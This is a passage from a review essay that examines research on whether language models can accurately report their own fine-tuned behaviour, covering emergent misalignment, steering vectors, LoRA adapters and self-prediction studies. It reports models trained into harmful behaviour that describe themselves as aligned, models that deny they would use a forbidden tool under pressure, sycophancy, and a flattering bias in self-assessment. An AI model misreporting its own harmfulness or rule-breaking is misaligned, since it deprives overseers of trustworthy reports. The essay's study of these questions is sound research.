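| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

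The bad examples raised both scores in every case, and the good ones then lowered both for the full-size GPT-4.1. Across all fifteen models, the rank correlation between measured harm and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers could use self-reports as a warning sign, but not as a replacement for tests of behavior.

The smaller models fit this conclusion less well. Training on correct trivia answers barely changed how harmful mini was but cut its self-rated harm by more than half. Training on secure code made mini much less harmful, yet its self-rated harm went up. The high correlation also depends heavily on the models at the extremes. Without the three original models and the three trained on wrong trivia answers, the correlation among the remaining nine is only about 0.2, calculated from the published averages. Nine is a small sample, and removing both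 ends of a range tends to weaken any correlation, but the self-ratings separate very harmful models from harmless ones much better than they rank the models in between.

The trivia results also have a more mundane possible explanation, which is that these models learned to answer questions wrongly. GPT-4.1 normally calls itself harmless, so after this training it might call itself harmful just because that is the wrong answer. Training on correct answers would then restore the original reply, even in a model that still behaved badly, and this is roughly what happened to mini and nano. This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4.1 also rated itself as harmful after training on insecure code, which contains no wrong answers to questions of this kind.

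### Whether a report is just more of the trained behavior

One objection is that Cocola's model gave its answer only because it had a bold personality. A bold person asked to describe their attitude in one word might well say "bold", and so might an actor playing one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) raise the same objection about harmful models in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Training on harmful advice may make a model act like a malicious assistant in general. Such an assistant would call itself misaligned, so the model can give the right answer without any access to its internal states.

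Such a self-report could still be useful, because if one personality produces both the risky choices and the word "bold", the word is evidence about the choices. But the self-report would not show that the model has any self-knowledge, and it would stop being useful if training changed the choices without changing the personality.

Numerical ratings don't avoid the problem, because a reckless character would pick a high number just as it would pick a bold word. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the models trained on wrong trivia answers looked least harmful when they had to rate themselves with a number. Ratings would be more convincing if they tracked the degree of the trained behavior, so that a model trained to gamble in 60 percent of its choices rated itself lower than one trained to gamble in 90 percent. Neither Cocola nor Bozoukov and colleagues tested this.

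Plunkett and colleagues did test for degrees, in a different setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character chose whichever option had the higher total

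ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices per character and none of the weights. The researchers then asked each model to imagine being Macbeth and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They compared these reports with the weights that best explained the model's actual choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the same models answered without the fine-tuning, it was 0.10 and −0.01.

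A general personality can't explain this result, because the preference weights are random and no single trait connects them. Macbeth might like small condos with high ceilings, while another character wants a noisy refrigerator. It is doubtful, however, that the models were reporting on themselves. Every example was about a named character, so the model could have learned that Macbeth dislikes low ceilings much as GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 is Paris. Asking the model how heavily Macbeth weighs ceiling height, without telling it to imagine being him, would test this. If the answers were just as accurate, the experiment would be measuring what the model knows about Macbeth.

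Plunkett and colleagues also say that they did not test for introspection, and that learning the preferences may have taught the models to report them as a side effect. Training the models on correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for characters whose weights they had not practiced reporting. It also helped with new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

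The French and German task addresses another part of the objection. A malicious personality has no reason to prefer German, so a model that answers in German because harmful agents do must be applying a description of itself to a task unrelated to harm, rather than just repeating a word that training made likely. However, the description could still come from the personality, and a model that has become disobedient might simply break the rule.

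To win Make Me Say, the model must never write the secret word, so when it names "ring" as the word it is trying to get the user to say, it does something its training discouraged. Asking for a definition is a weaker test, because a definition of "ring" is close to a hint, and the model has practiced giving hints. Even the direct answer might come from association, since a model that keeps steering conversations toward weddings and bells is likely to produce related words such as "ring".

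The most direct check would be to ask the model the same question about someone else. If a risk-trained model also rated a stranger or a rival chatbot as unusually risk-seeking, its self-report would seem to reflect a general tendency to give risk-related answers. If only its self-rating changed, the objection would be much weaker. Bozoukov and colleagues, Cocola, and Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models only about the models themselves. Blandfort and Pawar came closest to this check with a comparison to AI agents in general, but their models had no newly trained behavior to report.

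### When reports and behavior come apart

If one personality produced both a model's behavior and its description of itself, the two should change together, but Weckauff and colleagues found that they do so only with some training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then gave each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it more closely resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security models were among the most harmful of the six. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, less sharply.

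They also showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful.

This counts against both the idea that self-reports reliably follow behavior and the simplest version of the objection, which doesn't explain why a malicious personality would always describe itself as aligned. The personality could be lying, or the training could have changed the traits behind its harmful answers without changing those behind its self-description. Weckauff and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, they found that the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were almost unrelated.

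The result for insecure code may be compatible with the finding by Bozoukov and colleagues that a similar model usually reported writing insecure code. The two groups asked different questions. Weckauff and colleagues used descriptions of such things as stereotypes and harmful advice, which did not appear in the model's training on code. A model could correctly report that its code is insecure and still fail to report that it has become harmful in other ways. The harm scores also count the worst of ten answers, so a model that usually behaves well could be partly right to describe itself as aligned.

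Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, separated reports from behavior more directly. They added steering vectors to the activations of four small open models, without fine-tuning them, and measured the effect on two gambling games and two questionnaires. Vectors built from a model's own risky and safe choices changed how it played, with a median effect 42 times the typical spread for random vectors. Their effect on the questionnaires was 1.8 times that spread, too small to count. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but never changed the play. By combining a vector of each kind, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks.

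Pushing these models toward risky choices was therefore not enough to make them call themselves risk-takers. The vectors built from a model's choices were also narrow, keeping only 7 percent of their effect when the model played the other game. Cocola's lottery models look similar, since they learned to choose in a certain way without learning to describe it well. The varied stories about investments and galaxies may have worked better because they mainly share the general idea of risk, which a model can apply to itself as easily as to a choice between A and B.

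## The view that fine-tuning strengthens a concept the model already has

The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues extracted from risky choices did not change self-reports, but Wang and colleagues trained a vector that did. They kept the weights of Gemma 3 12B fixed and trained only the vector on the examples of risky choices, adding it to the model's activations. Gemma then described itself as risk-taking at least as reliably as it did after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

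They think this suggests what fine-tuning does in many cases of out-of-context reasoning. If the model already has a concept of risk, for example, training only has to push the model toward it, which would make these results less mysterious than they seem.

### What an adapter adds to the activations

In the formula for a LoRA layer, h = (W + (α/r)BA)x, the adapter contributes the term (α/r)BAx. If b₁, …, bᵣ are the columns of B and a₁, …, aᵣ are the rows of A, this contribution is

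(α/r)BAx = (α/r) [(a₁·x)b₁ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ]

After training, the directions b₁, …, bᵣ are fixed, and the input x affects only the strength of each one. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore describes each term as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

A rank-1 adapter has only one direction, so its contributions to all tokens lie along the same line. The adapters that Wang and colleagues trained had rank 64. If the strengths of their 64 directions varied independently from token to token, the contributions to two tokens would typically be close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

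Suppose the adapter's contributions to all tokens are parallel. Each contribution is then s(x)u, where u is a fixed vector and s(x) is a strength. If s(x) is nearly equal to a constant s, we can remove the adapter, add su instead, and get nearly the same output.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the contributions were parallel, using adapters on a single layer. They took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet. This gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs, and almost all the pairs had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

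This is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the researchers took absolute values, an adapter that pushed some tokens toward risk and others away from it would have passed the check, and no constant vector can do that. A model's activations also have much in common whatever the text is about. If μ is the average activation, the contribution splits into two parts:

(α/r)BAx = (α/r)BAμ + (α/r)BA(x − μ)

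The first part is the same for every input. When μ is large compared with x − μ, almost any adapter, even one that has learned nothing, will push all inputs in roughly the same direction.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) included such adapters in a study of 18 open models. They measured how closely an adapter's change for each input matched its average change. On 17 ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for trained adapters, but it was also 0.84 for adapters filled with random numbers. A better test is to replace the adapter with a constant vector and see whether the model still does what it learned.

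### Replacing the adapter with a vector

Wang and colleagues extracted vectors from their adapters by either taking the first principal component of the contributions, which is the main direction they share, or scaling each contribution to length 1 and averaging them. They then set the vector's length to match the average strength of the adapter's contributions. In the Functions task, the extracted vectors also let Gemma identify the hidden function, though less reliably than the adapter did.

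Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the adapters on questions about risk, functions and cities. The researchers added the vector only at the last token before the answer for risk, and only at the codename for functions and cities.

The codename matters because a model may have several hidden facts to learn. Each run that Wang and colleagues describe hid one function, such as 3x + 2, or one city, such as Tokyo, while Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities from the same model. Adding the same vector everywhere can't make one codename mean Paris and another mean Tokyo. Five vectors could, if each acted only at its own codename. A LoRA adapter can do this, since each row aᵢ can respond to one codename while bᵢ supplies the vector for its city. In these tasks, fine-tuning would therefore give a meaningless name the meaning of a familiar one.

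Adapters on a single layer unexpectedly worked better than adapters on all layers. When the researchers trained adapters on all layers, Gemma almost completely failed to identify functions or cities. A single-layer adapter worked for 3x + 2 at many early and middle layers, but for Tokyo it worked less well and only around layers 14 to 16. Wang and colleagues suspect that single-layer adapters do well because they overfit the training data less. A model may therefore fail at this kind of inference just because of how it was trained.

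An adapter on a single layer can only add to that layer's output. Training that changes many layers could work in other ways, so it is risky to apply the result to GPT-3.5, which learned its functions and cities through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

Gröger and colleagues partly address this concern, because their adapters covered every layer. When they kept only the part of each adapter's contribution that was the same for all inputs, the models retained 85 percent of their gains on the 17 tasks and 86 percent on nine trained behaviors, such as answering in a particular language. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved the inputs in a common direction about as consistently as LoRA did.

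But the models did not always need the constant part. Removing it one way left 61 percent of the gain on the ordinary tasks, and removing it in two other ways left 75 and 84 percent. The trained behaviors depended on it more. Removing it left 57 percent of the gain for simple rules, such as repeating the last word of the input, and 33 percent for traits such as a persona. None of these tests required a model to infer a latent fact.

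If a vector stands for a familiar concept, it may also make related words more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the extracted vectors by the matrix Gemma uses to turn its final activations into word scores. For a model trained to play safe, the ten highest-scoring words included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and several foreign words for reducing something, as well as the unrelated word "clarinet". Vectors for risk-taking also produced readable words at many layers, but the vector for Tokyo produced fragments such as "teger" and "arrer". The direct evidence that a vector stands for a recognizable concept therefore covers only risk and safety.

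### Self-reports from a single vector

Bozoukov and colleagues extended these tests to insecure code and the word game Make Me Say. The table shows the share of answers they counted as self-aware. The extracted vectors are the first principal components of the rank-1 adapters' contributions.

| What the researchers trained or added | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
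| Large adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The comparison slightly favors the rank-1 adapters, because the researchers report only the best layer for each behavior. The large adapter's rank is also unclear, since the main text gives 32 and the appendix 64. Neither problem changes the main result, that one vector produced nearly as many accurate self-reports as the adapter it replaced. A rank-1 adapter's contributions are always parallel, so the new finding is that their strength can be constant too. The scores cover only self-reports, so they don't show whether a model with the added vector also writes insecure code or plays the game well.

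Bozoukov and colleagues then tested whether there is one general direction for self-awareness. They trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on risky choices and another on insecure code. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they tried each vector on the other subject, the model gave self-aware answers about its code 18 to 22 percent of the time with a risk vector, and about risk 10 or 11 percent of the time with a code vector. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain.

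In a further test, they removed from each vector its component along the other, and the self-reports hardly changed. This result was almost guaranteed, because removing the shared part of two vectors with cosine similarity c takes away only c² of each vector's squared length, which here is at most 0.27², or about 7 percent.

The low similarity is not strong evidence either, because Wang and colleagues found that even training runs on the same function can produce dissimilar vectors. The failure to transfer is more informative, but without scores for the untuned model, we can't tell whether 22 percent is a small effect or no effect.

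A model could have a general ability to report on itself even if the vectors did not transfer at all. That ability would presumably lie in the model's original weights, and the vectors would only supply what the model reports. Vectors for different behaviors would therefore differ even if the model had this ability.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the self-reports about risk come at least partly from an introspective mechanism, because they persist when training can change only a single vector. But a vector that makes the word "cautious" more likely in general will also make it more likely in the model's answers about itself, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

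*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* distinguishes noticing that a concept has been injected into a model from naming that concept. In its experiments on Gemma 3 27B, researchers added a vector for a concept such as bread and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. They consider naming the concept unremarkable, since adding the bread vector makes the word "bread" likely. Noticing the injection is harder, and the two abilities mostly depend on different parts of the model. When the researchers kept the internal features that normally produce the answer "no" from responding to the injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Correct naming, measured by making the model begin its answer by saying it had noticed an injected thought, fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

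The lottery question seems to test whether the model can name a change in its behavior more than whether it can notice one, since the question mentions the fine-tuning and the model only has to supply a word. A harder question would be whether training had changed the model's choices at all.

Still, a vector may do more than supply a word. In the same study, researchers trained a vector that raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without producing false alarms. They think it mainly amplified an ability the model already had. A vector trained on risky choices could conceivably strengthen both the concept of risk and the tendency to report it, but the risk experiments don't separate these effects.

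A behavior such as speaking French makes it easier to distinguish a report of the behavior from the behavior itself. A model asked about its habits can reply in French, or it can say in English that it speaks French. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained adapters that pushed a model's activations toward the direction of a learned behavior while it answered questions about itself. This push alone could make the model switch to French, so they added a second training objective to keep it describing the behavior in English. They see no reason to expect a behavior's direction to influence self-descriptions without such training, because the model's usual claims about being helpful and harmless tend to dominate.

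### Whether the concept was already there

Wang and colleagues suggest, in what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk, London or division by four, and that many of its circuits use that representation for different purposes. Training on one task would push the model toward that representation, and the other circuits would then respond to it as well. This would explain why a model trained only to predict distances can answer questions about food.

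An experiment at Google DeepMind supports the second part of the hypothesis. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. The training prompts asked for the kind of answer the word named, and the examples showed such answers. For one such word, the example answers were all wrong. When asked what that word meant, Gemma described answers that lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content.

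The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. Across seven kinds of answer, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83 percent. Since only the embedding had changed, the ability to describe it must have come from the original model.

A word's description sometimes failed even when the word itself worked. One new word made Gemma overuse "like" as much as the examples did, but the word's description closed only 32 percent of the gap. Cocola's lottery models had a similar problem.

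Gröger and colleagues tested whether a constant vector's effect depends on what the model has already learned, using saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA adapter could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors did about as well as the adapter. This fits the idea that a vector uses an ability the model already has, whereas an adapter can sometimes build a new one.

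But one result in the same study makes this idea harder to prove. Two of the trained behaviors, a letter cipher and a lookup table, follow arbitrary rules that the model could not have learned in pretraining. Adapters reduced to their constant part kept 74 percent of the gain on these, less than on the other behaviors, but vectors trained from scratch learned both as well as LoRA did. The researchers explain that the vector adds the table and the original model supplies the ability to use one.

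A single vector can therefore hold new information, so its success does not prove that the model already had the concept. This matters for functions because, although Gemma very likely has a representation of dividing by four, it is less clear that any model has one for adding 883, which GPT-3.5 learned to do. If a vector could teach Gemma to add 883, it might combine existing concepts of addition and a number, or it might store a new rule.

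### Vectors with similar effects and little in common

For a hidden city, an obvious candidate for the steering vector is the model's activations for "London" minus its activations for "City 12345". Adding this vector at the codename should make the model treat the codename as London. Wang and colleagues built such vectors from many uses of each name and found that they worked well in early layers.

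The trained vectors barely resembled the obvious vectors. In the Functions task, a trained vector was no more similar to the obvious vector for its own function than to the obvious vectors for other functions. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

Two vectors can look very different and still share the part that matters. Suppose they are c + n₁ and c + n₂, where c is the useful part and n₁ and n₂ have the same length and are perpendicular to c and to each other. Their cosine similarity is then

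|c|² / (|c|² + |n₁|²)

If c accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length, the two vectors' similarity to each other is only 0.1, but each one's similarity to c is √0.1, or about 0.32. If the obvious vector for a function were c, a trained vector should be noticeably more similar to it than to the obvious vectors for other functions. Wang and colleagues did not find this, so the useful part is probably not the obvious vector.

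There may be several quite different ways to get the same behavior. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of the new word, Gemma suggested "lack", which people would not normally take to mean "brief". Yet when the researchers asked the original model for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

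Gröger and colleagues found more order among vectors for the same behavior. They trained vectors for each behavior several times and tested points on the straight line between two of the resulting sets. Even the worst point on a line typically kept 99 percent of the gain. The same test would be useful for Wang and colleagues' vectors. If vectors from different runs share a useful part, their average should keep it while the unrelated parts partly cancel out. If they work through separate mechanisms, the average might not work at all.

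Gröger and colleagues also compared trained vectors with ones extracted from differences in activations. The trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best extraction method 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well answers followed the desired behavior. This may help explain why the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues extracted from risky choices did not affect self-reports, while a trained vector did. The two groups also used different models and questions, so the method may not fully explain the difference.

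### How training could find Paris

Fine-tuning may store a vector that makes "City 50337" mean Paris, but this doesn't explain how training finds that vector when the data contain only distances and directions.

One plausible explanation starts from the way training adds up errors. Let v be the vector added at the codename and Lᵢ(v) the model's error on the i-th training item. Training looks for a vector that makes the total error small:

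L(v) = L₁(v) + L₂(v) + … + Lₙ(v)

A single distance favors any vector v that makes the codename behave like a place on the right circle. Each training step adjusts v slightly to reduce the error on a few items, and only a vector that makes the codename behave roughly like Paris can do well on nearly all the items. The evidence would accumulate in v over thousands of steps, and the model's existing knowledge of geography would determine the direction of each adjustment.

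On this explanation, Treutlein and colleagues are right that training combines scattered clues, and Wang and colleagues are right that the result can be a simple vector. The model would not need to work through the list of distances when asked about the city, because the name would already mean Paris. This fits Evans's suggestion that some of the reasoning happens during training.

Wang and colleagues studied finished vectors and did not trace how they developed. Someone could save the vector at regular intervals during training and ask the model about the city using each saved version. The model might first place City 50337 in Europe, then in France, and only later identify it as Paris.

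However, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models had trouble with nearby cities, so the codename probably does not come to work exactly like "Paris". Training can add anything to a vector that lowers the training error, including a tendency to predict large distances. This may be one reason trained vectors look so unlike the obvious ones.

Parity Learning is harder to explain this way. A vector at each variable's name could easily store whether the variable is 0 or 1, but it is unclear how training would find that vector. A single variable has almost no association with the parity of a total, so the first updates to its vector should largely cancel out. Mixture of Functions is hard to explain for a different reason, which is that it has no codename at which to add a vector. Wang and colleagues did not test either of these tasks or the one with biased coins.

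### What a preference for sports teams does to political opinions

If fine-tuning pushes a model toward a general concept, it should also affect the model's responses on other subjects connected with that concept. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this with American sports teams. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on 99 examples in which it named a team from the South as its favorite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

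He had registered nine questions in advance, each asking for a number from 0 to 9. On each of eight questions, the original model gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time. Both fine-tuned models gave more varied answers, and on some questions their typical answer moved by several points. For example, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally answered 1. They also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original model had answered 5.

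But the two models mostly changed in the same way, and neither moved clearly to the left or the right. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and both supported abortion, usually a liberal one.

This counts against the idea that training on Southern teams strengthened a broad concept of the South, including its politics. A defender of the steering-vector account could reply that training strengthened a different concept that both datasets shared. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having. This reply is reasonable, but a suitable concept is easy to name after seeing the results. The account would be easier to test if researchers extracted the vector first and used it to predict which answers would change.

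The models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or said they had meant a different number. The coastal model was the less coherent of the two and once explained its support for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A model that produces noise will give more varied ratings whatever it was trained on.

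The datasets were not ideal for separating these possibilities. Every example used the same question, and Terry describes the coastal set only as teams from coastal states, which could include Florida and Texas, so the two sets may have overlapped. A third copy trained on teams from all over the country would have been a useful comparison. If its political answers had changed in the same way, the region of the teams could not have been the cause.

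## The view that self-descriptions are about AI assistants in general

A language model is trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, and it could use what it learned there to answer questions about itself. If asked whether it would lie under pressure, it might describe in the first person what assistants usually do or are supposed to do. Blandfort and Pawar make the most thorough case that ordinary models do roughly this. If they are right, we can learn little about a particular model from its self-descriptions, however fluent.

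### Predicting when a model will back down

Blandfort and Pawar treat self-knowledge as a model's ability to predict its own behavior. They ran nine evaluations of behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, picking wrong exam answers that earn more points, and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of twelve entries. The study compared fifteen ways of predicting what the models did.

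The sycophancy evaluation measures a model's tendency to go along with the user. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each of 57 academic subjects. A prediction method must predict this rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A method that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero because it doesn't identify the subjects in which the model is more likely to give in.

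Llama 3.3 70B said it would never give in, whatever the subject, so its self-report scored zero. When it was shown the exact questions and predicted its own response to each, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average of the other models' rates of giving in correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at +0.37.

Other models' behavior can predict Llama's because some subjects make most models give in. Llama could use this shared pattern to predict its own behavior, so an accurate prediction wouldn't prove self-knowledge. The questions about AI agents in general control for this. Blandfort and Pawar also checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior of the model under test. The table gives the average correlations over all nine evaluations.

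| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, with the exact items | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

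Seeing the items made the predictions much more accurate, but asking about the model itself did not. A model's predictions also fit its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fit the other models' behavior.

Giving models a record of their past behavior led to the same result. When the researchers showed a model its measured rates in other situations, its predictions reached +0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same record. Claude might be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's histories. On average, a model did no better with its own history than with another model's.

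### Where there is something to know

A weak self-prediction means little if all the models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behavior is specific to a model. Let r be the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share specific to the model is then about

1 − (r/c)²

If c is 0.9 and r is 0.6, for example, the share is about 0.56. The measured share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because the models mostly score lower on the same subjects. It was largest for demographic bias and for two measures from the airline evaluation: how often the model broke the rules and how often it passed the customer to a human.

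These three measures are the best place to look for self-knowledge, and their results are less one-sided than the averages. With the exact items, correlations were 0.20 higher for the question about the model itself than for the question about AI agents on both airline measures, and the two questions tied on demographic bias. But each model had only seven airline conditions, so these correlations are very noisy. Other models' answers about themselves also did about as well as or better than the model's own on all three measures, so the wording of the question may have mattered more than whose behavior the model was describing.

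Item-informed self-predictions did add a little to what the other models' behavior could predict, with a partial correlation of +0.12. Some self-knowledge could explain this, but so could reading the questions well. The researchers wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before scoring the final data. Nine held, one held in part and three failed, including an expectation that self-knowledge would appear mainly in two particular evaluations.

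### What the word "you" changes

Asking about "you" did change the answers. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher accuracy for themselves on the exam questions, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern a flattering bias.

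Models' flattering answers about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. When asked in general terms about picking wrong answers for points, models underestimated their own rate by 2 percentage points on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. But in the evaluation of whether a model would use a forbidden tool under pressure, every model denied that it would, and their estimates were 42 points too low on average, so a model's denial is poor reassurance.

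A follow-up with the six smaller models helps explain the difference. The researchers changed only the subject of the final question about each situation. The models answered exactly zero 72 percent of the time when the question asked about "you", compared with 49 percent when it asked about a generic agent. They tended to treat "would you" as a question about what they should do, and the generic version as a question about how often something happens.

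The wording also explains why the generic question did so much better when the models saw only a description. The original descriptions addressed the model as "you" throughout. When the researchers rewrote them in the third person, the generic question lost its advantage, with correlations of +0.07 for the model itself and +0.06 for a generic agent. The results still show that asking about the self adds no accuracy, but they don't show that the generic question is always better.

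### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models lack self-knowledge because nothing in their training rewards it. They tried to add such training by fine-tuning four models, each on records of how often it says yes, a tendency that varies between models. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The target answer was the model's measured rate, such as 83.

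They then compared each model's predicted acquiescence gap with its actual gap. The gap is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". On categories absent from the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose for all four models. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

But the training also changed how often the models said yes, so its labels were partly out of date by the end. After training, Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (+0.95) than with its new behavior (+0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed most, also partly described its old behavior. Llama's figures fit this claim less well than Qwen's, because its predictions matched its new behavior (+0.93) better than its old behavior (+0.74). Llama may have detected the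 change, or training it to give certain answers may have shifted its behavior toward those answers.

After the training, Gemma 4 31B's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41. The training also made Gemma more typical, so the other models' behavior became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29. All four models had some gain on demographic bias after this subtraction, but none of the training consistently improved self-reports about sycophancy or exam accuracy.

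### Models that predict themselves better than others do

Blandfort and Pawar took the idea for this training from *Looking Inward* (2024), which had a more hopeful result. Binder, Chua and colleagues directly tested whether a model has privileged access to itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own answers to short prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. If everything useful is in the training data, the two models should predict Llama's behavior about equally well, or GPT-4o might do better because it was more capable.

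A typical question gave a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked for the second character of the answer the model would give. The model had to reply without writing the answer out first. On kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4 percent compared with 36.6 percent. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent.

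The models' predictions about themselves also reflected how likely they were to give each answer, though their training data did not include those probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues trained the models only on the most likely answer to each prompt, yet training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities on an animal task from 23.0 to 8.7. Training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3.

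In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, the researchers changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes such predictions by simulating itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write or the main character's name in a story they would write, since a long text is hard to simulate before writing the first word.

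Simulation of this kind is much narrower than knowing one's habits. The study agrees with Blandfort and Pawar on sycophancy. Llama learned to predict with 74.5 percent accuracy whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would influence its answer. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, reached 76.5 percent.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training on short prompts with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation for its self-reports about how it tends to behave barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

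### Whether a similar model would do just as well

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o may have a more ordinary explanation than introspection. The two models differ in many ways, and another model closely resembling Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and design a test around it.

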